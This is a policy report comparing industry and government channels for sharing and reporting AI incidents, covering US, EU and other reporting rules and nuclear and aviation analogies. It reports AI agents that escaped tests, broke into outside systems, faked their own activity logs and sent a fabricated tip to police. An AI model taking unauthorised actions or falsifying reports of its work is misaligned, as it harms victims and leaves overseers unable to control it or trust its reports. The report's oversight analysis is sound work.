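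Logs from AI systems are full of personal data, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and work. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal details that are not directly tied to the threat, or use a tool that removes them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*. This is manageable for a break-in, where the useful parts are server names, times and commands, but much harder when a chatbot has harmed someone, because the conversation is the evidence. EU data protection law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but it sets stricter conditions for health information. Instead of the real conversation, a company can often share a description of how the model failed, or an invented conversation that triggers the same failure.

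Legal privilege keeps a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. A company that sends its lawyers' report on an incident to another firm will usually lose that protection. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but a developer and the company its agent broke into may not qualify, since they may soon be suing each other. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, though companies often use it as an excuse to share nothing. With some extra work, a company can have its engineers write a plain timeline for partners and its lawyers write a separate analysis of fault.

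### Sharing and the duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. This fits the two-firm example, because such a duty makes sharing less attractive. However, the Forum does not estimate the size of the effect, and its members would benefit from lighter duties. Calderone's remark about paused programmes also suggests that legal risk discourages sharing, but it concerns fear of lawsuits rather than reporting duties.

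The strength of the argument depends on what triggers the duty to report. If a law requires a report because an event has happened, as California's does, a company that keeps quiet in the forum still has to report it. Its silence only makes a breach harder to discover, and lawmakers have no reason to protect that. The Forum has a better case when sharing leads a company to discover an incident. Suppose one developer passes on a jailbreak, and a second searches its own records and finds that somebody has already used it to cause serious harm. The second developer now has to report an event it would not have known about otherwise. A law could remove much of this disincentive by giving companies that find incidents this way extra time to report, or by barring regulators from using forum messages as evidence.

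The 2015 Act already combines voluntary sharing with compulsory reporting in roughly this way. It limits what regulators can do with shared indicators, leaves every other duty to report to the federal government in place, and preserves protection for whistleblowers. Compulsory reporting may have reduced sharing somewhat, but companies have worked under the combination for a decade and still lobby to keep it.

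The public has the strongest claim to know about an incident when a company can expect little or nothing in return for sharing what it knows. Services Australia had no jailbreaks to trade, so OpenAI could expect only goodwill in return for an early warning. However patient the companies in the two-firm example were, patience would not lead them to warn an outsider that has nothing to give back. Voluntary sharing could even leave the victim worse off, if the developer's competitors learned of an intrusion before the owner of the server did.

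Confidentiality should therefore cover the technical discussion, including the wording of a jailbreak, the layout of a sandbox and the engineers' guesses about what went wrong. It should not cover the fact that an incident happened or the identity of the company responsible. The victim should have a right to be told both within a fixed time. The public can usually wait a little longer, until publication no longer helps an attacker. Congress could write this rule into the Act at the next renewal, which must happen by 11 December 2026 to avoid a third lapse.

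## What do government-led channels do, and how have they performed?

The 2015 Act protects companies that share information, and governments also run their own channels. Most of the US ones are voluntary, but the EU and several US states require companies to report certain incidents. A few governments have begun to demand warnings from foreign companies or to promise each other warnings. Most of these channels are less than two years old, and some have only been announced.

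### Voluntary programmes in the United States

The US government proposed or launched six voluntary arrangements between January 2025 and October 2026. The last column of the table covers only publicly disclosed uses, so a confidential channel may be used more than the table shows.

| Arrangement | What exists | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook (January 2025) | A checklist for reports and an account of what the agency does with them | Two exercises, both before publication |
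| AI-ISAC (called for in July 2025) | An undecided memo, as of February 2026 | None |
| Coordination group (July 2026) | An announcement, with no list of members | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Signed commitments, with deadlines in December and January | One follow-up meeting |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | A review of how companies notify the government | One case, involving visa applications |
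| Ten practices for agent incidents (October 2026) | Published guidance | None |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with companies and foreign governments through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how members and anyone else can send it information about AI incidents and flaws. Reports should describe the incident or flaw, how the sender found it, the AI systems affected, the attacker's methods and technical traces, and the impact. Companies can email the Collaborative or use CISA's reporting service. CISA's staff then check the information, compare it with what other agencies and partners know, and pass on a warning, withholding the sender's identity where necessary.

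This is close to what an ISAC's analysts do, and it is free to join. It could have suited Hugging Face in July, when the company had found traces of an intruder but did not know who it was. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but neither it nor OpenAI mentions CISA in its account of the response.

CISA prepared the playbook through two exercises in 2024, in which officials and companies talked through invented incidents. Lucas took part in one and, in his notes, *Thoughts*, praised how the agency ran it but called "information sharing" too broad a problem. A large group might include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and even two federal departments can have very different missions and powers. He suggested asking what each organisation lacks, and suspected that companies already have enough channels but think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits. The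 July attack partly supports his view, since Hugging Face needed one specific fact from one company. But OpenAI's staff did not yet know that fact, so the risks of sharing can't explain the whole delay.

The AI-ISAC has made even less progress. The White House called for it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no launch date. Officials were still weighing several options and didn't want to duplicate what companies already ran. The IT-ISAC also objects to such duplication. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

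The coordination group resulted from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. In it, AI developers and the companies that run banks, hospitals, energy networks and other essential services share information about software flaws found by advanced AI systems and try to avoid duplicating repairs. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in. The group includes developers of open-source models, but the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name any members.

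The group's scope covers only part of what went wrong that month. OpenAI could have used the group to warn hospitals and banks about the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's Artifactory. The group handles software flaws, so a warning that the agents were loose on the internet would have fallen outside its scope, though OpenAI could still have raised it there.

### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

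On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for incidents involving such agents during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, describes them. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise human oversight of it or the operator's limits on its task. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration now uses in place of "AI".) A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

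In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The agencies accept that one event can be both, so a case like the July break-in would count as both, at least in federal guidance.

Several practices correspond closely to mistakes OpenAI had made during the summer.

| What the agencies advise | What happened in the summer of 2026 |
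|---|---|
| Confirm that monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day |
| Keep logs that agents can't alter | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs |
| Pause similar agents and check them for the same behaviour | OpenAI found another version running six days after it believed it had stopped them all |
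| Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target | OpenAI disclosed a week after its first statement that the agents had used accounts on four services |

The close fit is unsurprising, because the agencies wrote the practices after OpenAI, METR and Redwood had published their findings. The harder test will be a kind of incident nobody has seen yet, such as an agent making unauthorised payments, which the agencies list among the control incidents that need not involve hacking.

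The last three practices cover whom a developer should notify. It should warn the affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. It should then meet its legal reporting duties and voluntarily send further details, including near misses, to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Finally, it should inform the public where and when it has to. The agencies want the voluntary reports to explain what the agent did without permission and why, which a list of compromised computers would not show. The US therefore now has a federal contact point for near misses, as companies would have under the SAFE proposal, but there are no figures on whether anyone has used it.

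Some companies might hesitate to report incidents because of where the reports go. The 2015 Act generally gives companies immunity for sharing information with the federal government when they use the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a report sent straight to NIST or the NSA may not be protected. Sending the report to CISA first would probably help, but a near miss with no cybersecurity element might still not qualify.

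TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices neglect the organisations that agents break into. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says that about half involved an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent, so the guidance is not mainly addressed to them. As examples of slow discovery, he cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a May breach by Google's Gemini model, which Google took about four months to confirm.

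He overstates the point, because the agencies do tell developers to notify victims. But a city police force would need different advice, such as which of its own records to keep and whom to call if it suspects that an AI agent sent a message. His suggestions include keeping audit logs for longer and checking an agent's account of its own actions. Both are sensible, although a security company has an interest in recommending more logging.

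He also objects to the definition, which treats an agent that follows an attacker's hidden commands as "instructed", so a prompt injection attack is not a control incident. Such an attack is still a cybersecurity incident, and NIST already has guidance for those, which narrows the gap. But a victim often can't tell which kind of incident it is, and shouldn't have to before asking for help.

The practices are voluntary. ExecutiveGov reports that members of a NIST industry group gave feedback on them, which may make companies more willing to adopt them. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that they will shape contracts and insurance questionnaires. Law firms have a commercial reason to predict this, but courts often do consider official guidance when deciding what a careful company would have done. The agencies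 did not address legal privilege, so a developer's lawyers may still advise against handing over transcripts.

After its May workshop, NIST planned to update its main incident guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also plans a standing community of responders, which could run exercises. Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, so a guide that assumes a person reads each alert would already be out of date when it was published.

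### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord

On 4 October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend how the government could respond better, including by using its existing powers. It has 120 days to report, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

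On 17 October, Clayton described incident reporting as a central priority and said the Task Force was considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He wants a process for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate their responses. He also said companies are responsible if their AI products hack websites.

The Force has also told companies that reporting and repairing incidents is a mandatory national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which summarises reporting by Anadolu Agency and Axios, adds that nobody has specified how the government would check compliance or punish a company that stayed silent. No statute or regulation backs the demand, so companies can ignore it if they accept some political damage.

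The Force has one recorded case. During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic informed the department. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, which is much more than receiving a report. But it was an easy case. The department said it had processed none of the applications and its systems were not compromised, so it had little to patch. The victim was also a federal department, and a small business might not get the same attention.

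Some companies may be reluctant to report to the Force because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue AI companies for deceiving consumers. A developer's lawyers would want to know whether a report to the Force could reach the FTC. The Force could settle this by publishing rules on who sees reports and for what purpose, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

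The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns what happens inside each company. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that the signatories agreed to set up:

- monitoring of models during training and use, including for hacking and other unintended access to computer systems
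- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and problems get fixed
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord with his June order, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release.

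On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

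These measures would help with the failure inside OpenAI, where early warnings did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. An internal team assigned to follow up on unresolved alerts might have connected the warnings to the outage. However, the published commitments don't require a company to warn other companies, and Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, did not sign them.

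### Compulsory reporting

Laws that require reports are more specific. The table compares four sets of rules, none of which requires the authority to help the companies contain an incident.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; otherwise 15 | The national market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Take appropriate measures within 7 days, such as ordering a recall |
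| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice (most capable models) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; otherwise 15 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No set response |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Review reports and publish yearly totals |
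| New York RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No set response |

Europe's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed it, and Meta refused. Developers that haven't signed must still report incidents under Article 55 "without undue delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days.

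The Code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights elsewhere, so it matters for agents that escape. The Hugging Face break-in looks much more like a serious cybersecurity breach than a case of "serious harm to property". On that reading, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July, five days after it connected its agents to the attack. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, because its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August. There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI reported.

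The deadlines all start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that reads its logs only once a year could meet every deadline in the table. The EU Act partly deals with this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

The Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took about 12 weeks to report to the victim, shows another limit of these rules. If they had all applied, which is unlikely, and the clock had started on 12 August, when OpenAI had a written record, OpenAI would have had to notify New York by 15 August, the AI Office by 17 August and California by 27 August. Services Australia heard on 10 September, two weeks after the last of these deadlines. But none of the rules would have required the officials who received those reports to tell the Australian government.

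Article 26 of the EU AI Act does create one duty between companies. A deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. A hospital that found its diagnostic software giving dangerous advice would have to tell the software's maker straight away. This is the most useful of these rules for the supply chain, because the maker can then warn other hospitals. The duty applies only within a chain of suppliers and customers, so it would not have helped Services Australia.

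To preserve evidence, a provider must inform the authorities before changing a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. It can send an incomplete first report and add to it later, so it can meet a short deadline without having to guess.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, interprets causation broadly. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by acting on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical case. The provider would have to report this even though a person made the final decision. To limit duplicate reporting, the guidance would generally require providers already under equivalent reporting rules, such as the NIS2 Directive, to report under the AI Act only breaches of fundamental rights.

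That system has no track record. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Authorities are unlikely to receive many Article 73 reports before then. Article 55 already applies to the developers of the most capable models, but the AI Office has not made clear how many reports it has received.

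California's system is running, but the public mainly knows that it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly totals, which will show whether developers have reported anything. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, or that companies did not comply.

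The state's attorney general has put more pressure on OpenAI than the reporting law has, first by ordering it to provide information and then by suing it. Officials can use these ordinary investigative powers only once they know there is something to investigate, and in this case they knew because the companies and the press had already told the public.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has reported under it yet. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers that operate in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline, which would make New York's rule the practical standard even though California passed its law first.

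### Bills in Congress

Federal law does not yet require AI developers to report AI incidents as such. A pending bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would create a national database but leave reporting voluntary. Under the bill, NIST, working with CISA, would have a year to set up a confidential way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics to report confirmed or suspected AI incidents.

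The bill defines a safety incident broadly, as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. Many near misses would qualify, and so would a deployer's report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. NIST would have to separate safety incidents from security incidents and give all reports about the same event a single identifier, which would solve the counting problem in the existing public databases.

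Senator Mark Warner's proposals are much stricter about what happens before a model's release than about reporting incidents. Developers of the most capable models would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days before launch or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. They would face no penalty for failing to report an incident, even if a model had hacked a hospital. Warner may have judged that companies will report more if they can't be punished for reporting late, as when pilots report to NASA. But pilots get limited immunity for reporting promptly, while the database would promise companies only confidentiality.

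The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. An earlier proposal by Warner and Senator Thom Tillis for a voluntary database failed this way in 2024. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due a few weeks after the new Congress begins, so its recommendation on mandatory reporting may matter more than any bill now pending. A strict federal rule could also replace part of California's, because SB 53 lets the state accept federal reporting standards that are at least equivalent.

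### Channels across borders

An AI agent can reach computers in another country as easily as nearby ones, and the victim's government may struggle to tell an accident from an attack. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced on the 25th that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and start a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios. They were due to hold another exchange by November. Neither government appears to have reported using the incident channel.

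Such a channel could be particularly valuable if a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped from a test and broke into an American power company. Beijing could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the break-in, and Washington could then treat it as an accident and ask for the agents' server names. Without that explanation, American officials would see skilled hacking from Chinese machines and might assume Beijing had ordered it.

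The record of past hotlines between the US and China is not encouraging. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and China declined. A government in a crisis may prefer silence to admitting fault, and a hotline can't change that. The channel also depends on what each government knows. Since developers in the US have no federal duty to report an escaped agent, the US government might have nothing to pass on until the company chose to report it.

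Australia and Singapore have taken a more direct approach, demanding immediate notice from the companies themselves. Australia made its demand after the Medicare case. It has no AI safety law yet, so its government relies on companies' goodwill and on the embarrassment of a public rebuke from the prime minister, which drew an apology from OpenAI.

Australia and Singapore already have fast reporting rules, but these apply to operators of critical infrastructure. Australian operators have 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact and 72 hours for lesser ones, while Singapore gives operators of its most important computer systems two hours. These deadlines are much shorter than California's, but operators can't report intrusions they haven't noticed, and Services Australia didn't notice one for nearly three months. To help in such cases, a law would have to require the developer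 whose agent caused the intrusion to report it, even if that developer is based abroad.

Governments that demand immediate notice also have to be able to receive it. Services Australia took about 36 hours to find OpenAI's email, so a two-hour deadline for sending it would have achieved little. Each government could give the few dozen companies able to build such agents a phone number that someone answers at night. This would cost far less than a new law and could be ready much sooner.

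## Which tasks suit industry channels and which suit government ones?

Companies are usually better at tracing and stopping an AI incident, because they hold the logs and can shut the systems off. Governments are better when a company refuses to act, or when a warning has to reach people outside the industry's own groups. It is less obvious who should spread warnings and collect lessons, but other industries have tried both kinds of channel for decades. Researchers who look to nuclear power and aviation for models are mostly optimistic about adapting them to AI, according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Three American schemes suggest that the details matter a lot.

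### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Nine months later, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and discuss its weaknesses privately with the managers. It also passes useful lessons on to other plants.

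INPO membership is formally voluntary, but the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to join, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes. INPO's inspections also affect each plant's insurance premiums, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The companies insure each other against harm to the public too. If an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Devanney, a critic of the federal regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it drove the companies to set up INPO. Plant operators already had liability cover when Three Mile Island failed, so insurance alone was not enough to prevent an accident.

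American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have usually produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Output isn't the same as safety, though a plant that seldom shuts down unexpectedly is probably better run. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper from the industry's trade body, NEI, credits the plants' own culture and a strong independent regulator as well as INPO.

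That regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. According to an NRC document, the companies gave INPO ample authority to press individual members, while the NRC kept the legal duty to check that each plant follows federal rules. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania needed both INPO's pressure and the NRC's legal power. INPO had criticised its management for years before the NRC closed it in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

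INPO gets candour by keeping its findings private, but this means the public may not learn about problems at a plant. Campaigners who obtained its reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire complained that the reports described problems missing from the public licensing record. INPO and the NRC have written agreements on coordination, but these are not legally binding, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

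AI developers resemble the nuclear companies in that there are few of them and a disaster at one would damage public trust in all. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* suggests building on this, along with peer pressure and the threat of regulation. But the utilities of 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost almost nothing by helping another plant, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that could make membership a condition of cover, and they don't need a US licence that a regulator could take away.

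### Aviation: reports to NASA instead of the regulator

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

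The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA still funds the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, publish the reports in a searchable database, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent in about two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports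 can't show how common a mistake is. NASA also can't make anyone fix the problems reported.

AI companies also have many near misses for each disaster, and their agents' logs could make the reports unusually detailed. The anonymity and immunity that ASRS offers pilots would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among several hundred thousand, but a report about a thousand agents escaping from a hacking test could come from only a handful of developers. Pilots value immunity because the FAA could otherwise ground them, whereas a US developer faces few official penalties for an escaped agent, so the government has little to offer in exchange for a report. Stricter mandatory reporting rules could therefore make a voluntary system more attractive, if prompt reporting reduced the penalty.

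An AI version might work better if individual engineers could use it. The OpenAI staff who noticed agents exchanging messages in late May could then have described the messages to an outside analyst without waiting for the company to decide whether the event mattered. Staff who report would need protection from their employer as well as from the government.

### Automated Indicator Sharing: a government channel that shrank

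CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to carry out the 2015 information-sharing Act. The free service lets participants' computers exchange signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, without anyone writing a report. The figures below come from a 2025 review of the programme by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

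| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume collapsed in 2022 because a single federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because one private security platform joined and contributed 89% of the collection open to all participants. The inspector general found that CISA had not done enough to recruit other participants. Running the service costs about $1 million a month, which came to more than $110,000 per participant in 2024.

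Quality was a problem even when participation was high. In a review of 2019 and 2020, DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A company can't tell from an address alone who used it, when, or whether blocking it would cut off innocent customers. The ten private participants who answered questions for the 2025 review found AIS useful, but the inspectors had approached 135 organisations, and those that disliked the service may not have replied.

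Participation in AIS fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, even though the Act's liability protection was in force throughout. This suggests that fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason companies hold back. The protection may be necessary, but it did not keep participants in a channel that gave them little they could use.

Any government channel for AI would share a weakness of AIS: a few developers would supply most of the content, and losing one could leave it with almost none. AIS also works best against attackers who use the same server against many victims. An AI agent improvises, so a list of addresses may help only its current target. Other companies need an account of how the agent got out, which people have to write and read.

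### Comparing the channels task by task

A good channel is fast, attracts candid reports, reaches everyone affected and is independent of whoever is at fault. For some tasks it also needs the power to compel people, or access to secret intelligence. No existing channel has all these qualities.

Early warning depends mostly on speed and candour. The Frontier Model Forum's members can send each other a jailbreak in a form that engineers can test immediately, though they have more reason to hide their own agents' misconduct. Gekker and colleagues see gaps in the Forum's participation, depth on security and arrangements for sharing during live operations. Governments know things about foreign hackers that companies can't find out, but often have to remove the useful details before telling anyone. On 22 June 2026 the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable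 of serious hacking were months from wide availability, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The warning may have helped security chiefs win bigger budgets, but Hugging Face could not have learned from it which server to look for three weeks later.

Companies are better at attribution when the intruder is another company's agent, because the agent's developer holds the matching records. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their two incidents within a day of comparing evidence. Governments are more useful when the culprit is a foreign state or a criminal group, or when a developer denies responsibility and only a court order would produce the logs.

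Containment falls to whoever runs the affected systems, and a government usually has to ask them to act, though it can also order them to. US export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The shutdown also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Such an order would be worth the disruption if a developer refused to stop an agent that was attacking hospitals. In the summer's break-ins, the developers stopped their agents once they understood what was happening, so compelling them to investigate would have helped more than compelling them to stop.

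Industry channels did worst at warning victims outside their membership. Services Australia waited 83 days for a warning from OpenAI, which had no reason to send one beyond goodwill or embarrassment. A government can set a deadline and punish a company that misses it. Governments also keep lists of whom to call at public bodies and infrastructure operators. However, none of the main reporting laws requires an authority to pass a report on to the victim. It would be quickest for the developer to contact the victim directly within a legal time limit and copy in the national cyber security agency, which could follow up if the victim didn't reply.

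A company can also email a victim abroad within minutes, without involving a diplomat. ICANN contacted foreign registries directly during the Conficker outbreak. But companies can't conduct foreign relations, as Gekker and colleagues point out, so only a government can assure another government that nobody ordered an attack. The technical notice shouldn't wait for that diplomatic assurance.

Whoever writes the public account of an incident needs independence and the power to demand evidence. OpenAI published a long report on the July attack within about five weeks of admitting its part, but it decided which days the outside investigators would study. Australia's release of its emails on the Medicare breach was franker in one respect, because it showed that government staff took 36 hours to read OpenAI's message. Government bodies can lack independence too. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that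 Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government. A separate part of the state should run any official inquiry into such a case, just as air accident investigators are separate from the aviation regulator.

Learning from incidents afterwards seems to work best when people with industry expertise do the analysis and a neutral body hosts it. INPO's inspectors know how to run a nuclear plant, and NASA's analysts know aviation but can't punish anyone. NASA publishes what it learns, while INPO mostly doesn't. Lessons from AI incidents should be published, as Accascina proposed for the SAFE exchange.

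| Task | Better placed | What decides it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Industry for technical details; government for threats from foreign states | Speed and candour; access to intelligence | Moderate: official figures exist for AIS, but the Forum publishes none |
| Attribution | The companies involved, unless the culprit is hidden or denies it | Who holds the logs; power to compel | Weak: mostly one case, Hugging Face |
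| Containment | The company that runs the system | Speed | Strong: only it can act at once, and both sides did so in July |
| Warning outside victims | The developer, under a legal deadline | Coverage; power to compel | Moderate that goodwill is too slow; weak that a deadline would work |
| Cross-border notice | The developer to the victim; one government to another | Speed; official assurance | Weak: no publicly known use of the US–China channel |
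| Public account | An independent investigator with legal powers | Independence; power to compel | Moderate: company-set limits in July, and long practice in aviation |
| Learning afterwards | A neutral host with industry experts | Candour; independence | Moderate: decades in nuclear power and aviation, almost nothing yet in AI |

### The case for industry and the case against it

People who favour industry channels often argue that most of the experts work outside government. The Institute for Law and AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners, describes the US government's AI teams as typically small and overextended, while most of the country's AI security talent works in companies, universities and non-profits. Devanney makes a similar argument about nuclear power, contrasting INPO's experienced operators with the regulator's "inept" staff. Speed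 also matters. Gekker and colleagues note that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, so a slow channel would mostly deliver outdated information.

But the government's lack of expertise doesn't settle the question, because a government could borrow engineers temporarily far more easily than a developer could become impartial about its own agents. The institute proposes finding ways to bring outside specialists into government during a crisis. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also finds the government "playing catch-up" and lists incident response among the capacities it needs to build.

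Critics of industry channels stress that conflict of interest. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing models while they are in use, ranks self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the measures the paper considers are blocked under self-regulation because they require a trusted third party to certify a company's claims. Self-regulation does best on monitoring a model's written reasoning, which depends heavily on the developer's cooperation. The ranking is partly due to the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry bodies with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. If the planned Standards Authority, modelled on the brokerage regulator FINRA, hired independent auditors, much of this criticism might not apply to it.

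Others worry that the largest companies will use joint bodies to burden smaller ones, a practice Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission called "moat-digging". This is a serious objection to industry-written standards but a weak one to shared warnings, since a start-up isn't harmed by being told that its server has been hacked. Government channels can concentrate power too. Leicht expects the state to take more control of advanced AI on security grounds, and warns that this could give intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees that control. He accepts that the security risks are real and wants solutions that spread some of the power.

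### Companies that ask governments to coordinate

Many companies want more government involvement of certain kinds. On 14 May 2026, ten trade associations representing businesses from software makers to community banks and chemical distributors published the *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (American Fintech Council, 2026). Their twelve requests included a national assessment of AI security risks, more tests of advanced models with federal agencies, and closer work with allies on reporting and responding to incidents across borders. They asked the administration to revive the meetings between officials and infrastructure companies that had run under CIPAC, and to work with Congress to renew the 2015 Act.

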